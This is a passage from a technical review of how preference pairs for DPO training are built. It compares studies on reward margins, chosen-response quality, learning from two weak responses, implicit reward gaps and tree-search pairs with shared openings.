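A common method is to sample five responses from the model, score them with a reward model and pair the best with the worst. Sampling more responses can make the trained model worse, even though it should give a better chosen response and a wider margin. In *Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025), raising the number of samples from 5 to 400 lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 45.2 to 42.0 percent.

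To find out why, they drew 200 responses to each prompt and calculated the mean reward μ and the standard deviation σ, which measures how widely the rewards spread. They then picked seven responses per prompt: the lowest, the highest, and those closest to μ − 2σ, μ − σ, μ, μ + σ and μ + 2σ. Seven levels allow 21 pairings in which the chosen response has the higher reward. They built a dataset from each pairing and trained four models on it, producing 84 trained models.

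The table shows the length-controlled win rates when the chosen response was at μ + 2σ. The two models marked "SFT" are base models that the researchers fine-tuned themselves.

| Rejected response | Llama-3-8B SFT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Mistral-7B SFT | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| μ + σ | 15.9 | 34.6 | 11.2 | 21.9 |
| μ | 18.6 | 47.8 | 16.7 | 26.8 |
| μ − σ | 18.9 | 47.7 | 17.5 | 30.5 |
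| μ − 2σ | 19.5 | 48.2 | 18.1 | 32.6 |
| Lowest of 200 | 14.8 | 42.6 | 15.3 | 30.9 |

In every column, the win rate rises as the margin widens, then drops when the rejected response is the lowest one. Between those extremes, the win rate changes little for the Llama models and more for Mistral-7B-Instruct. Across all 21 pairings, the best rejected response for all four models was at μ − 2σ. It worked best when the chosen response was at μ + 2σ for both Llama models and when it was the highest of the 200 for both Mistral models.

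Whether the worst response works well as the rejected one thus depends on how many were sampled. If rewards follow a normal distribution, the worst of five is on average about 1.2σ below the mean, and the worst of 200 about 2.7σ below. Xiao and colleagues therefore recommend using the worst of five random samples as the rejected response and the best of as many samples as practical as the chosen one. With this rule, more samples generally improved all four models, although Llama-3-8B-Instruct got slightly worse between 100 and 200 samples.

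They explain the failure of the extreme pairs as overfitting. Pairing the highest response with the lowest produced the lowest training loss of the six datasets they tracked, yet the resulting models did worse on AlpacaEval. Pairing the highest with the one at μ + 2σ had the opposite problem, as the loss hardly fell. They add a mathematical argument. The expected distance between the best and worst of *n* samples grows roughly as

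$$2\sigma\sqrt{2\ln n},$$

and with such a large difference in reward the loss is close to zero, which leaves little to learn. However, reward-model scores do not enter the DPO loss, so the argument works only if responses that are far apart in reward are also easy for the model to separate, which the loss curves suggest but the formula does not prove.

Distance alone also does not explain the shape of the curve well. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, lowering the rejected response from μ to μ − 2σ barely changed the score, but the much smaller step from there to the lowest sample reduced it by more than five points. The lowest of the 200 samples may often be a different kind of text, such as one that breaks off or repeats itself. The model could quickly learn to avoid such texts without getting better at answering.

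### Why the results differ

One reason is that the studies use different scales. Suppose a model meets each of four constraints independently with a probability of one half. The number it meets then has a standard deviation of one, so margins of one, two and three constraints correspond to 1σ, 2σ and 3σ. The conversion is rough because some constraints are much harder than others. But on this scale, a margin of 1σ is too narrow in both studies, and larger margins do better. Kim's experiment stops before the range in which Xiao and colleagues saw scores fall. Under the same assumption, about a quarter of all responses meet exactly one of the four constraints, so a rejected response that meets only one is an ordinary failure rather than an outlier.

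The wide pairs in the study by He and colleagues are more extreme. The top score is 9, so a margin of four or more requires a rejected response scoring 5 or less, well below the average of most models in the pool. Such responses are unusual, like the lowest of 200 samples.

Noise in the scores is unlikely to be the main cause of the disagreement. If a judge's errors have a standard deviation of one point, two responses that truly differ by one point will come out in the wrong order about 24 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for responses that differ by three points. A program that counts constraints makes no such random errors, so narrow margins should do more harm when a judge provides the scores. Instead, narrow margins were associated with a larger loss under Kim's exact scores (five points on IFEval) than under the judge's scores (1.29 points on average), although points on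 different benchmarks are not equivalent.

The stronger explanation is that other properties change along with the margin. In the study with 17 models, Phi-3-mini's style could account for part of the poor result with wide pairs. He and colleagues also don't report matching the groups on the quality of the chosen response. Xiao's experiment avoids the style problem because one model generates all the responses to the same prompts. The most extreme pairs still do worse there, so style cannot be the whole explanation.

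In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) trained with an iterative form of DPO that keeps a pair only if its margin reaches a set minimum, which they varied from 1 to 5. The length-controlled win rate changed by at most 2.4 points and was best at a minimum of 3. Raising the minimum from 1 to 5 also lowered the average score of the rejected responses from 3.70 to 0.92 and the number of pairs from 148,764 to 1,815. The win rate may have changed little because the margin matters little, or because clearer pairs made up for the loss of most of the data. Each result comes from a single run, so the advantage of 3 is uncertain.

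The quality of the responses matters as well as the gap between them. In Xiao's experiment with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, three pairings had the same margin of 2σ, but their win rates ranged from 38.8 to 47.8 percent and rose with the quality of the chosen response. Pan and colleagues likewise advise developers to include both high-reward responses and clear preferences in their data.

### Gaps measured by a language model's probabilities

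All the margins so far come from a program, a reward model or a judge. DPO's loss contains another measure, the implicit reward gap, which is β times the difference between the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses. Researchers can calculate it with any preference-trained model, using the same model before that training as the reference. A small gap means that preference training did little to favor the chosen response over the rejected one.

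In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) kept the 10 percent of pairs with the smallest gaps in each of four public datasets and used these pairs to train the Tülu 3 8B SFT model with DPO. They calculated the gaps with a pair of Llama-3-8B models. The table gives the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. Before DPO, the model's win rate was 2.6 percent.

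| Dataset | Smallest gaps, 10% | Random 10% | Full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.9 | 16.6 | 17.8 |
| Skywork | 20.6 | 19.6 | 18.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4 | 17.5 | 18.4 |
| RLHFlow | 19.9 | 18.6 | 18.7 |

The selected pairs matched or beat the full dataset every time, but they beat random pairs by only about one point. SDPO, a rival method that favors pairs with a large gap in the model's probabilities, did no better than random selection on any of the four datasets. This looks like evidence for narrow margins and against the results of Kim and colleagues.

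Qi and colleagues base their justification on the DPO gradient, which gives a pair less weight as its implicit gap grows, so pairs with small gaps should move the model more. But they calculate the gap using a different model from the one they train, and for the model they train, every pair has the same weight at the first step. The gradient also depends on the difference between the directions in which the two responses would push the model. If the responses are very similar, this difference is likely to be small, so even a pair with a large weight may change the model little.

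A small implicit gap need not mean a narrow margin in quality. Qi and colleagues rank pairs by the signed value of the gap, so they first select pairs in which the scoring model gives the rejected response the higher score. If this happens in more than a tenth of the dataset, every selected pair is of this kind. Some of these pairs will be mislabeled, but others will have a wide quality margin that the scoring model has not learned. The selected responses are also longer than average, which explains part of the method's advantage over random selection but not most of it. In a check with reward models trained on the Skywork data, selecting the longest pairs produced a little over a quarter of that advantage.

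*ξ-DPO* (2026) points out that the model being trained may initially give the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one, and that such a pair needs correcting however wide its quality margin is. It changes the loss so that pairs count for less once the gap between the two responses' probabilities under that model passes a threshold. The best threshold differed between datasets. A very permissive threshold led to repetitive text after training on a Llama dataset with small gaps, while a stricter one weakened results on a Mistral dataset with large gaps. A single numerical margin is therefore unlikely to suit every model and dataset.

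Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, come closest to separating quality from probability, although they study programming and mathematics. In their programming experiments, every chosen response is a verified solution by GPT-4o and every rejected one fails at least one test, so all pairs have the same margin when judged by pass or fail. For a 14-billion-parameter student model, the researchers selected rejected programs from a fixed set written by a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The student scored 63.1 percent on new problems when they favored programs to which the reference model assigned lower probability, and 61.9 percent when they favored more probable ones.

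Their explanation is that a probable wrong answer is often a near miss. Suppose the task is to return the largest number in a list. A program that returns the smallest number differs from the solution on the main point. One that fails only when every number is negative is mostly correct, so training against it also pushes the model away from much of what a correct solution contains. At the other extreme, replacing the rejected programs with random text of the same length added little beyond further training on the correct solutions. As in Xiao's experiment, a rejected response could be too far from a real attempt to be useful.

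This may be consistent with the preference for small implicit gaps in Qi and colleagues, because the two studies measure different things. A low probability under the reference model does not by itself imply a large implicit gap, which depends on how preference training changed the probabilities of both responses. Researchers could test the effect of the implicit gap on instruction-following directly by using prompts with verifiable constraints, fixing the number of constraints that each response meets, and comparing pairs with small and large gaps.

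## How good must the chosen response be?

Suppose a model usually meets three of the four constraints in the library prompt. A pair whose chosen response meets two constraints and whose rejected response meets one has the same margin as a pair with four and three, but both responses in the first pair are worse than what the model usually writes. SFT on that pair's chosen response would teach the model to do worse. DPO might still help because it trains on the comparison between the two responses, which favors meeting more constraints.

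Pan and colleagues conclude from theory and experiments that the quality of the chosen response matters most and that of the rejected one much less. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, argue that a clear difference in quality between two weak responses can improve a model whose own responses are better than both.

### The model that minimizes the DPO loss

Pan and colleagues derive the model that DPO would reach with unlimited data and training. They assume that, for a given prompt, the chosen responses follow a distribution $\pi_w$ and the rejected responses independently follow a distribution $\pi_l$. The DPO loss is then lowest for

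$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

The symbol ∝ means that the right-hand side still needs scaling so that the probabilities add up to one. Relative to the reference model, DPO favors responses that appear more often as chosen than as rejected. This result holds even if the Bradley–Terry model poorly describes how people compare responses.

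In the simplest case, a prompt has two possible responses, one good and one bad, and β is 1.

| | Good response | Bad response |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Share of chosen responses | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Share of rejected responses | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Chosen share divided by rejected share | 2 | 0.33 |
| Reference times this ratio | 1 | 0.17 |
| Model with the lowest DPO loss | 0.86 | 0.14 |

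The trained model gives the good response more often than it appears among the chosen responses. With a β of 0.1, the value in Pan's experiments, the odds of 6 to 1 would be raised to the tenth power, or about 60 million to 1. Real training stops long before the odds get that high, so the formula predicts the direction of the change better than its size.

Pan and colleagues take the formula as evidence that the chosen responses limit how good the trained model can be. If β is 1 and the reference model writes the rejected responses, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and $\pi_l$ cancel, and the best model is exactly $\pi_w$, so it writes like the chosen responses and is as good as they are. They also argue that changing the rejected responses makes little difference if the change only affects texts that rarely appear as chosen, since the ratio is low for those texts either way.

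Outside these special cases, chosen responses matter no more than rejected ones in the formula. If the good response makes up 60 percent of the chosen responses but 20 percent of the rejected ones, the ratios are 3 and 0.5, and the model with the lowest loss again gives the good response with a probability of 0.86. The worse rejected responses fully make up for the worse chosen ones. Experiments are therefore needed to find out which side matters more in practice.

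The formula also fails for pairs like those of Kim and colleagues. If every chosen response meets four constraints and every rejected one meets one, no response is chosen in one pair and rejected in another. The ratio is then infinite for the chosen responses, zero for the rejected ones, and undefined (zero divided by zero) for responses that meet two or three constraints.

### Responses that never occur in the data

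According to the coverage theorem of Pan and colleagues, DPO leaves the probability of such missing responses unchanged. The proof relies on the simplifying assumption that training can change each response's log-ratio without affecting the others.

A lookup table with one adjustable number per response comes close to this, but its probabilities must still add up to one. If the chosen response rises from 0.3 to 0.4 and the rejected one falls from 0.3 to 0.1, the combined probability of all other responses must rise from 0.4 to 0.5.

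In a neural network, where responses share parameters, a small training step with learning rate α on one pair changes the log-probability of any other response *y* by about

$$\alpha\beta s\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\cdot\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big),$$

where *s* is the sigmoid weight from the DPO gradient. The theorem would require this product to be zero for every response outside the data. That is very unlikely for texts that share words, layout and meaning with the pair. If a pair favors a notice with three exclamation marks over one with two, the step will also affect other notices with three exclamation marks, including some that are better than anything in the dataset.

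The chosen responses need not be excellent, but they must differ from the rejected ones in ways that point towards excellent responses. For example, if no pair contains one response that respects a word limit and one that doesn't, DPO does not directly train the model to respect word limits.

### Better chosen responses against worse rejected ones

Pan and colleagues trained the Tülu 3 8B SFT model on 41,633 prompts from UltraFeedback and, separately, on 4,603 from Open Assistant 2, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. They collected five responses to each prompt from several sources and used a Skywork reward model to rank them as best, high, medium, low and worst. They either kept the best response as the chosen one and varied the rejected one, or kept the worst as the rejected one and varied the chosen one. The scores are averages over three runs, and those for AlpacaEval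 2 are length-controlled.

| Chosen | Rejected | UltraFeedback: AlpacaEval 2 | UltraFeedback: IFEval | Open Assistant: AlpacaEval 2 | Open Assistant: IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 36.5 | 77.4 | 20.9 | 72.3 |
| Best | Low | 34.5 | 76.9 | 19.2 | 72.7 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2 | 76.7 | 19.3 | 71.4 |
| Best | High | 33.6 | 76.0 | 19.6 | 72.1 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 | 77.0 | 17.4 | 70.2 |
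| Medium | Worst | 26.7 | 75.8 | 17.0 | 70.4 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 | 76.5 | 15.2 | 66.5 |
| Before training | – | 12.7 | 74.3 | 12.7 | 74.3 |

The AlpacaEval results on UltraFeedback strongly support Pan's view. Improving the chosen response from low to best added 10.7 points, while worsening the rejected response from high to worst added 2.9. The margin between the two responses' reward model scores grew less in the first case (4.0 points) than in the second (5.3), so it cannot explain why improving the chosen response helped more.

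The rejected responses still had some effect. On UltraFeedback, scores on both AlpacaEval 2 and IFEval fell at every step as the rejected responses improved. Pan and colleagues report no steady trend as the rejected responses change, which is true for Open Assistant but not for UltraFeedback.

The IFEval results support this view much less. On UltraFeedback, improving the chosen response from low to best quality raised the score only from 76.5 to 77.4, and medium-quality responses led to a lower score than low-quality ones. Changing the rejected response moved the score slightly more, from 76.0 to 77.4. These data therefore give no reason to think that the quality of the chosen response matters more than that of the rejected one for following exact instructions.

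Every run on Open Assistant improved on AlpacaEval 2 but ended below the untrained model's 74.3 on IFEval. Raising the quality of the chosen responses reduced the drop from 7.8 points to 2.0. On UltraFeedback, IFEval rose in every run, even though the same reward model ranked the responses. The drop on Open Assistant is therefore hard to attribute only to the reward model, which judges general helpfulness and may overlook exact requirements.

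### Separating quality from the margin

In a further experiment, Pan and colleagues use six datasets built from the original UltraFeedback responses. Some share the same chosen responses and differ only in the rejected ones. The reward model scores most responses below zero, so a chosen score of −2.98 is better than one of −5.15.

| Average chosen score | Average margin | AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
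| −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0 | 76.9 |
| −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6 | 76.5 |
| −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2 | 75.1 |
| −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4 | 74.2 |
| −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3 | 73.8 |
| −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3 | 72.3 |

Raising the chosen response's score improved AlpacaEval 2 results more than widening the margin did. At a margin of about 3.5, raising the chosen score from −5.15 to −2.98 added 8.7 points. At a margin of about 1.4, raising it from −6.59 to −3.56 added 7.1 points. With identical chosen responses, widening the margin added 1.4 points in one comparison and 0.8 in the other. The comparison is reasonably fair because the changes in quality (2.2 and 3.0 points on the reward model's scale) were similar to the changes in margin (1.6 and 3.2).

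Here too, the quality of the chosen response mattered more than the margin on IFEval, adding 3.1 and 1.9 points compared with 0.4 and 0.9. Three of the six datasets left the model slightly below its original score of 74.3, and all three had a low chosen score or a narrow margin.

The 8.7-point gain reflects improvement in both responses in each pair, because when the margin is held constant, the rejected responses improve along with the chosen ones. Better responses in UltraFeedback also tend to come from stronger models, so style may account for part of the gain.

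### Learning from two weak responses

Geng and colleagues call the margin the delta. They hypothesize that in some natural preference pairs, the chosen response is no better than what the model can already write, yet the pairs are still useful for training. SFT on the chosen responses would not help or would do harm, but preference training on the pairs would make the model better than those responses.

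Under Pan's formula, DPO can improve a model even when the chosen responses are worse on average than the model's own. Suppose the reference model gives the good response 90 percent of the time, while the good response makes up 70 percent of the chosen responses and 50 percent of the rejected ones. SFT on the chosen responses would pull the model down towards 70 percent, whereas the model with the lowest DPO loss, with β at 1, gives the good response 95 percent of the time.

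Geng and colleagues observed the same pattern when they removed from UltraFeedback all responses by models rated near or above Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and trained the larger Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the rest. SFT on the chosen responses lowered its IFEval score from 78.2 to 59.9, while DPO on the pairs raised it from 78.2 to 81.1. The average gain over all eight benchmarks was smaller, from 63.9 to 64.5. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, trained the same way, did not improve on IFEval.

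In a more controlled experiment, they measured the number of bold section headings in a response. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct writes 5.9 of them on average.

| Training | Headings per response |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on responses with three headings | 4.4 |
| SFT on responses with two headings | 2.9 |
| DPO, three headings over two | 81.1 |
| DPO, two headings over three | 1.1 |
| DPO, three headings over three | 6.1 |

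No response in the three-over-two dataset had more headings than the model already wrote, yet after training the model turned nearly every word into a heading. Texts with dozens of headings became common although the data contained none, which is the opposite of what the coverage theorem would predict for a real network. The control runs rule out a general effect of DPO, because training on pairs with equal numbers of headings changed almost nothing and training on the reversed pairs lowered the count.

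The experiment also shows that a model learning from differences can overshoot. A document with eighty-one headings is worse than one with six, but the pairs contain no information about how many headings are too many. The same could happen with a model trained to prefer more detail or politeness.

To test the effect of overall quality, Geng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own answers to those of the 3B model on 50,000 prompts, so no chosen response was better than what the model could already write. IFEval rose from 78.2 to 80.0, while the average over eight benchmarks rose only from 63.9 to 64.3. Reversing the pairs lowered the average to 63.2 but left IFEval at 78.6, so about 1.4 points on IFEval depended on which response was preferred.

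### Matching a much stronger dataset

Most responses in the preference dataset for Tülu 3, an openly documented series of models, came from strong models, some with 70 billion parameters or more. GPT-4o scored the responses. Geng and colleagues kept the dataset's prompts, about 265,000 after removing duplicates, but replaced every chosen response with one from a small model and every rejected response with one from a still smaller model of the same family. They assumed the larger model's response was better without checking. They then trained the Tülu 3 8B SFT model on these pairs with DPO.

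| Preference data | IFEval score of the model that wrote the chosen responses | IFEval after training | AlpacaEval 2 after training | Average of 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 71.3 | 12.2 | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B over 0.5B | 44.2 | 72.5 | 15.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B over 1B | 76.5 | 75.0 | 24.9 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B over 1.5B | 64.0 | 78.6 | 36.1 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | several models | 80.4 | 32.8 | 63.0 |

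Training on the pairs from Qwen's 3B and 1.5B models matched training on the original data, with average scores of 63.4 and 63.0, although GPT-4o rated the chosen responses lower, at 3.98 out of 5 compared with 4.44. The recipe also worked with a different starting model, OLMo-2-7B-SFT, which averaged 55.0 after training on the weak pairs and 54.8 after training on its own, much stronger preference data.

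The 3B Qwen model is weak only on average. Over the 11 benchmarks it scores about the same as the Tülu model before training (57.5 against 57.2), but it scores twice as high on a mathematics test, so part of the average gain may come from imitating better answers. Imitation does not explain the gain on IFEval, where the Tülu model rose from 71.3 to 78.6 although Qwen scores only 64.0. Training on the original data gave an IFEval score 1.8 points higher, so strong responses still helped with following exact instructions.

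The quality of the chosen responses also doesn't predict which weak dataset works best. Llama's 3B model is much better at IFEval than Qwen's, and its lead over the smaller model in its pair is slightly wider (22 points against 20). Yet training on its answers raised the Tülu model's IFEval score by only half as much as training on Qwen's. Some other property of the pairs must matter, such as the kinds of mistakes that separate the two models.

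### Twenty-one pairs of models

Qwen 2.5 comes in seven sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, so a larger model can be paired with a smaller one in 21 ways. Geng and colleagues built a dataset from each pairing and had GPT-4o score 10,000 responses from every model on a scale from 1 to 5. The trained model's average over 11 benchmarks rose with the difference in score between the paired models until that difference reached about 0.55, then leveled off. The original Tülu 3 data followed the same curve.

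In the best result for each model that wrote chosen responses, SFT helped only when that model was stronger than the one in training, and stronger models helped more. With DPO, the gains stopped growing once the chosen responses reached the trained model's own level. DPO with chosen responses from the 3B Qwen model raised the average more than SFT on responses from the 72B model.

Picking the best result gives the larger models an advantage, because the 72B model can be paired with six smaller ones and the 1.5B model with only one. The larger models still showed no clear benefit, which makes the leveling off more convincing.

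Quality did matter when the chosen responses came from a model weaker than the one being trained. The 1.5B model scored 11.4 points lower than the Tülu model on average. Using its responses as the chosen ones raised the Tülu model's average by 2.1 points, less than expected from the difference in score. Two other pairings left the Tülu model worse than before training. In both, the chosen responses came from the strongest model, and the rejected ones came from the 32B or the 14B model.

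### Why the difference between two weak models can help

Geng and colleagues prove a version of their hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple method for sorting inputs into two classes. Each model is a direction in a space of *d* dimensions, and its accuracy depends only on the angle between its direction and the correct one. A student learns to prefer the labels of a better teacher, $\theta_c$, to those of a worse one, $\theta_r$. On average, a training step moves the student by

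$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \frac{\theta_c}{\lVert\theta_c\rVert} - \frac{\theta_r}{\lVert\theta_r\rVert}.$$

Dividing each teacher's vector by its length leaves only its direction. The cosine of the angle between a teacher and the correct direction measures how closely they align. The step's component in the correct direction is the better teacher's cosine minus the weaker teacher's, which is positive whenever the better teacher is more accurate, even if both are poor. For example, teachers that are 70 and 60 percent accurate have cosines of 0.59 and 0.31, so the difference is 0.28.

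The rest of the step comes from the teachers' mistakes. These do the most harm when they resemble, and so reinforce, the student's own mistakes. Such a resemblance is rare because two random directions in a space with many dimensions are almost perpendicular. For a student with 80 percent accuracy and the two teachers above, Geng and colleagues calculate that at least 90 percent of possible teacher pairs would help in a space of more than 2,000 dimensions.

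However, the possible gain in this example is tiny. If the mistakes are exactly perpendicular, the student's accuracy peaks at about 80.2 percent. With further training, the student turns towards the difference between the teachers, a direction that is only about 57 percent accurate. The proof therefore explains why the comparison can help a stronger student and why training must stop in time, but not gains as large as the Tülu model's. It also relies on the teachers' mistakes being random, whereas language models trained on similar text probably share many of theirs, and its loss lacks DPO's sigmoid and reference model.

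### High-scoring and low-scoring pairs

He and colleagues tested the effect of absolute quality on open-ended requests, again with the Tülu 3 8B SFT model. They used an LLM judge's score for the chosen response to sort pairs into high (8 or 9), middle (7) and low (6 or below) groups. Each group had the same distribution of score margins, so a pair scored 9 against 7 would be compared with one scored 3 against 1.

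The high group beat the low group by 9.35 points on average, with gaps of 9.22 on AlpacaEval 2 and 17.1 on ArenaHard. In the step-by-step test, requiring high scores raised the average by 1.36 points, three times as much as restricting the margin had. This gain was smaller because the baseline was again an ordinary mixture of pairs rather than the low group.

The Tülu model's own answers averaged 6.69 on the judge's scale, and every chosen response in the low group scored below that. The low group therefore tests what happens when a model learns to prefer responses worse than its own. So although the result looks like strong support for Pan's view, it may be weak evidence about the benefit of going from good to excellent responses.

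### A threshold near the model's own level

The two views would be compatible if improving the chosen responses helped a great deal only until they reached the trained model's own level. Beyond that level, further quality would add little, and the margin between chosen and rejected responses would matter more. Geng and colleagues found this pattern for their benchmark average, and it also fits the gap between He's low and high groups.

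It also fits the results of Kim and colleagues. They found that the margin mattered more than absolute quality, but their chosen responses to prompts with four constraints met either three or four. On test prompts with four constraints, the untrained model met 71.5 percent of the constraints, or 2.9 per prompt. The training prompts used different constraints, so this is only an estimate of the model's level on them, but even the weaker chosen responses were probably at or above that level. The table compares IFEval scores for rejection-sampling pairs with the same margin.

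| Constraints in training prompt | Margin | Chosen response misses one constraint | Chosen response meets all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 79.0 | 79.2 |
| 4 | 2 | 78.7 | 77.4 |
| 4 | 1 | 74.6 | 74.1 |
| 5 | 3 | 76.6 | 76.3 |
| 5 | 2 | 74.6 | 74.1 |
| 5 | 1 | 72.8 | 72.4 |

Perfect chosen responses did slightly worse in five of six comparisons, but better in four of the other six, which used pairs from tree search. The average difference across all 12 is zero. Differences in prompt difficulty could hide a small benefit, but a large one is unlikely.

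Kim and colleagues limit their conclusion to chosen responses that are "reasonably correct". Researchers could test this threshold with the study's prompts by fixing the margin at two constraints and comparing chosen responses that meet two, three and four constraints out of four. If the threshold is real, going from two to three should help much more than going from three to four.

### Results that a threshold does not explain

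On AlpacaEval 2, improving the chosen response still helps when it is already better than the model's own responses. In Xiao's experiment with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the win rate at a constant margin kept rising as the chosen response improved from μ, the mean reward of the model's own responses, to μ + 2σ. Pan and colleagues also found a gain of 5.6 points from their high tier to their best tier on UltraFeedback, but they do not report how the Tülu model's own answers score on that scale.

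One possible explanation is that the threshold depends on the benchmark. A response either meets a constraint or does not, whereas an LLM judge can always prefer a better-written answer. The averages of Geng and colleagues could hide such an effect, since AlpacaEval 2, which uses an LLM judge, is only one of their 11 benchmarks. But better chosen responses do not guarantee a higher score on AlpacaEval 2 either. Training on their weak Qwen pairs led to a score of 36.1, compared with 32.8 for the original Tülu 3 data, which had better chosen responses.

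In Pan's two datasets, the best responses on Open Assistant had an average reward of −3.00, and the high-tier responses on UltraFeedback averaged −3.22. The worst responses averaged −8.03 and −8.54. The chosen quality and margin were almost the same, but the pairs produced AlpacaEval scores of 20.9 on Open Assistant and 30.9 on UltraFeedback, and IFEval scores of 72.3 and 77.0. Reward scores are not strictly comparable across different prompts, but a gap this large in benchmark scores suggests that the prompts, the source of the responses or the ninefold difference in the number of prompts matter too.

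Chosen responses can also help when they are below the model's own level. Responses from the 1.5B Qwen model, far below the level of the Tülu model, still brought a small improvement, as did the weak UltraFeedback responses for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Below the model's own level, the gain seems to shrink gradually, at least when the chosen response is clearly better than the rejected one.

The hardest cases to explain are those that pair responses from the 72B Qwen model with responses from the 32B and 14B models. The chosen responses are well above any threshold. The differences between these models are probably small, which could explain why training didn't help, but not why it did harm. Pan's formula would also predict a gain. Suppose a reference model gives a good response half the time, and 95 percent of the chosen responses and 90 percent of the rejected ones are good. The model with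 the lowest loss at β = 1 then gives a good response 68 percent of the time.

Geng and colleagues saw the probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses fall during training on these two datasets. They suggest that this is especially harmful when both responses are much better than the model's own, because the model then learns to avoid good answers. The lost probability must go to other texts, and the DPO loss does not ensure that those texts are any good.

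## Does it help if both responses begin with the same text?

Both library notices begin with "The library has new hours!" and differ only from the next word on. A shared opening removes some of the irrelevant differences between two responses. It also has an exact effect on the DPO loss, because the log-ratio of a response is a sum with one term for each token:

$$h(y)=\sum_{t}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

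Here $y_{<t}$ is the tokens before $y_t$. In the shared opening, both responses have the same tokens after the same preceding text, so their terms are equal and cancel when the loss subtracts one log-ratio from the other. The table splits the log-ratios from the earlier worked example into two parts, with invented values for each.

| Part of the notice | Log-ratio, chosen | Log-ratio, rejected | Difference |
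|---|---|---|---|
| "The library has new hours!" | +0.4 | +0.4 | 0 |
| Everything after it | +1.6 | −3.4 | 5 |
| Whole notice | +2 | −3 | 5 |

The whole training signal comes from the endings. Both endings contain the words "a friend", but the terms for those words do not cancel because the model predicts them from different preceding text.

*Marco-o1 v2* (2025), which trains reasoning models on tree-built pairs, masks the shared opening so that it cannot contribute to the gradient. The mask changes nothing in plain DPO, where the opening's terms already cancel, but it would matter if the loss also included an SFT term for the chosen response. *TAB-PO* (2026) points out that, because of this cancellation, plain DPO does not directly raise the probability of a correct word in the opening when the model gives it too little.

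### Building pairs with a tree search

Kim and colleagues used Monte Carlo Tree Search to produce pairs of responses with shared openings. *Monte Carlo Tree Search Boosts Reasoning via Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) had earlier combined this search with DPO for reasoning tasks. The root of the tree is the prompt with an empty response. Every other node is a partial response, and each branch, called an action, adds a run of tokens to the response. The search repeats three steps: selection, expansion and backpropagation.

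In selection, the search moves from a node *s* along the action *a* with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a)+c_{\text{puct}}\,\Pi(a\mid s)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}.$$

This is the PUCT formula (Predictor + Upper Confidence bounds applied to Trees). *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the average reward the search has found so far after taking that action. Π(*a* | *s*) measures how likely the model is to write the action, using the geometric mean of the action's token probabilities. *N*(*s*) and *N*(*s*, *a*) count visits to the node and to the action. The constant $c_{\text{puct}}$, which Kim's group set to 1, controls how much the search favors rarely tried actions.

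Suppose the search has visited a node nine times. One action has an average reward of 0.70, five visits and a probability score of 0.5, so its value is 0.70 + 0.5 × 3/6, or 0.95. Another has an average reward of 0.55, one visit and a probability score of 0.4, so its value is 0.55 + 0.4 × 3/2, or 1.15. The search therefore tries the less successful action next. As visits accumulate, the second term shrinks and the choice comes to depend on the average reward.

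In expansion, the model writes four new actions from the selected node and completes each one four times. The verifier scores these completions, called rollouts, and their average score makes up 80 percent of the action's reward. The other 20 percent comes from a self-evaluation, where the model answers "yes" or "no" to whether the partial response follows the instructions so far. For this step, the model is told to ignore anything a program can check and to judge topic, characters and tone. If the four rollouts meet 75 percent of the constraints on average and the self-evaluation score is 0.9, the reward is 0.78.

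Backpropagation passes this reward up to the root. Each action's visit count on the path increases by one, and its *Q* becomes the visit-weighted average of the rewards beneath it. The tree is at most five actions deep.

The pairs come from sibling nodes, which are different actions from the same parent, so the two responses are identical up to the parent node. Kim and colleagues took a rollout from each sibling and kept the pair if the verifier's scores matched the required *c* and *r*. They did not use the self-evaluation in this step. Siblings directly below the root share only the prompt, so some pairs may have no shared opening. Kim and colleagues do not report how long the openings are.

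When prompts had five constraints and the chosen responses met all five, rejection sampling produced more pairs with wide margins, and tree search produced more with narrow ones. One would expect this if paired responses from tree search share the successes and failures of their common opening. For example, if a constraint limits word length and the opening contains a word that is too long, both responses fail that constraint.

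### The comparison with rejection sampling

To test the effect of shared openings, Kim and colleagues trained models on response pairs from tree search and from rejection sampling. When the chosen responses met all four constraints and the margin was three, models trained on tree search pairs scored 79.5 on IFEval, compared with 79.2 for rejection sampling. At a margin of one, the scores were 79.6 and 76.7.

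Tree search scored higher on IFEval in 19 of 24 such comparisons, and its average lead across all 24 was half a point. Rejection sampling scored higher in the other five. Two of these used four-constraint prompts, where the chosen response met three constraints and the rejected one met none (80.1 against 79.4) or one (80.1 against 79.9). The other three used five-constraint prompts, one with a margin of three and two with mixed margins. Rejection sampling also produced the highest IFEval score across the 24 comparisons.

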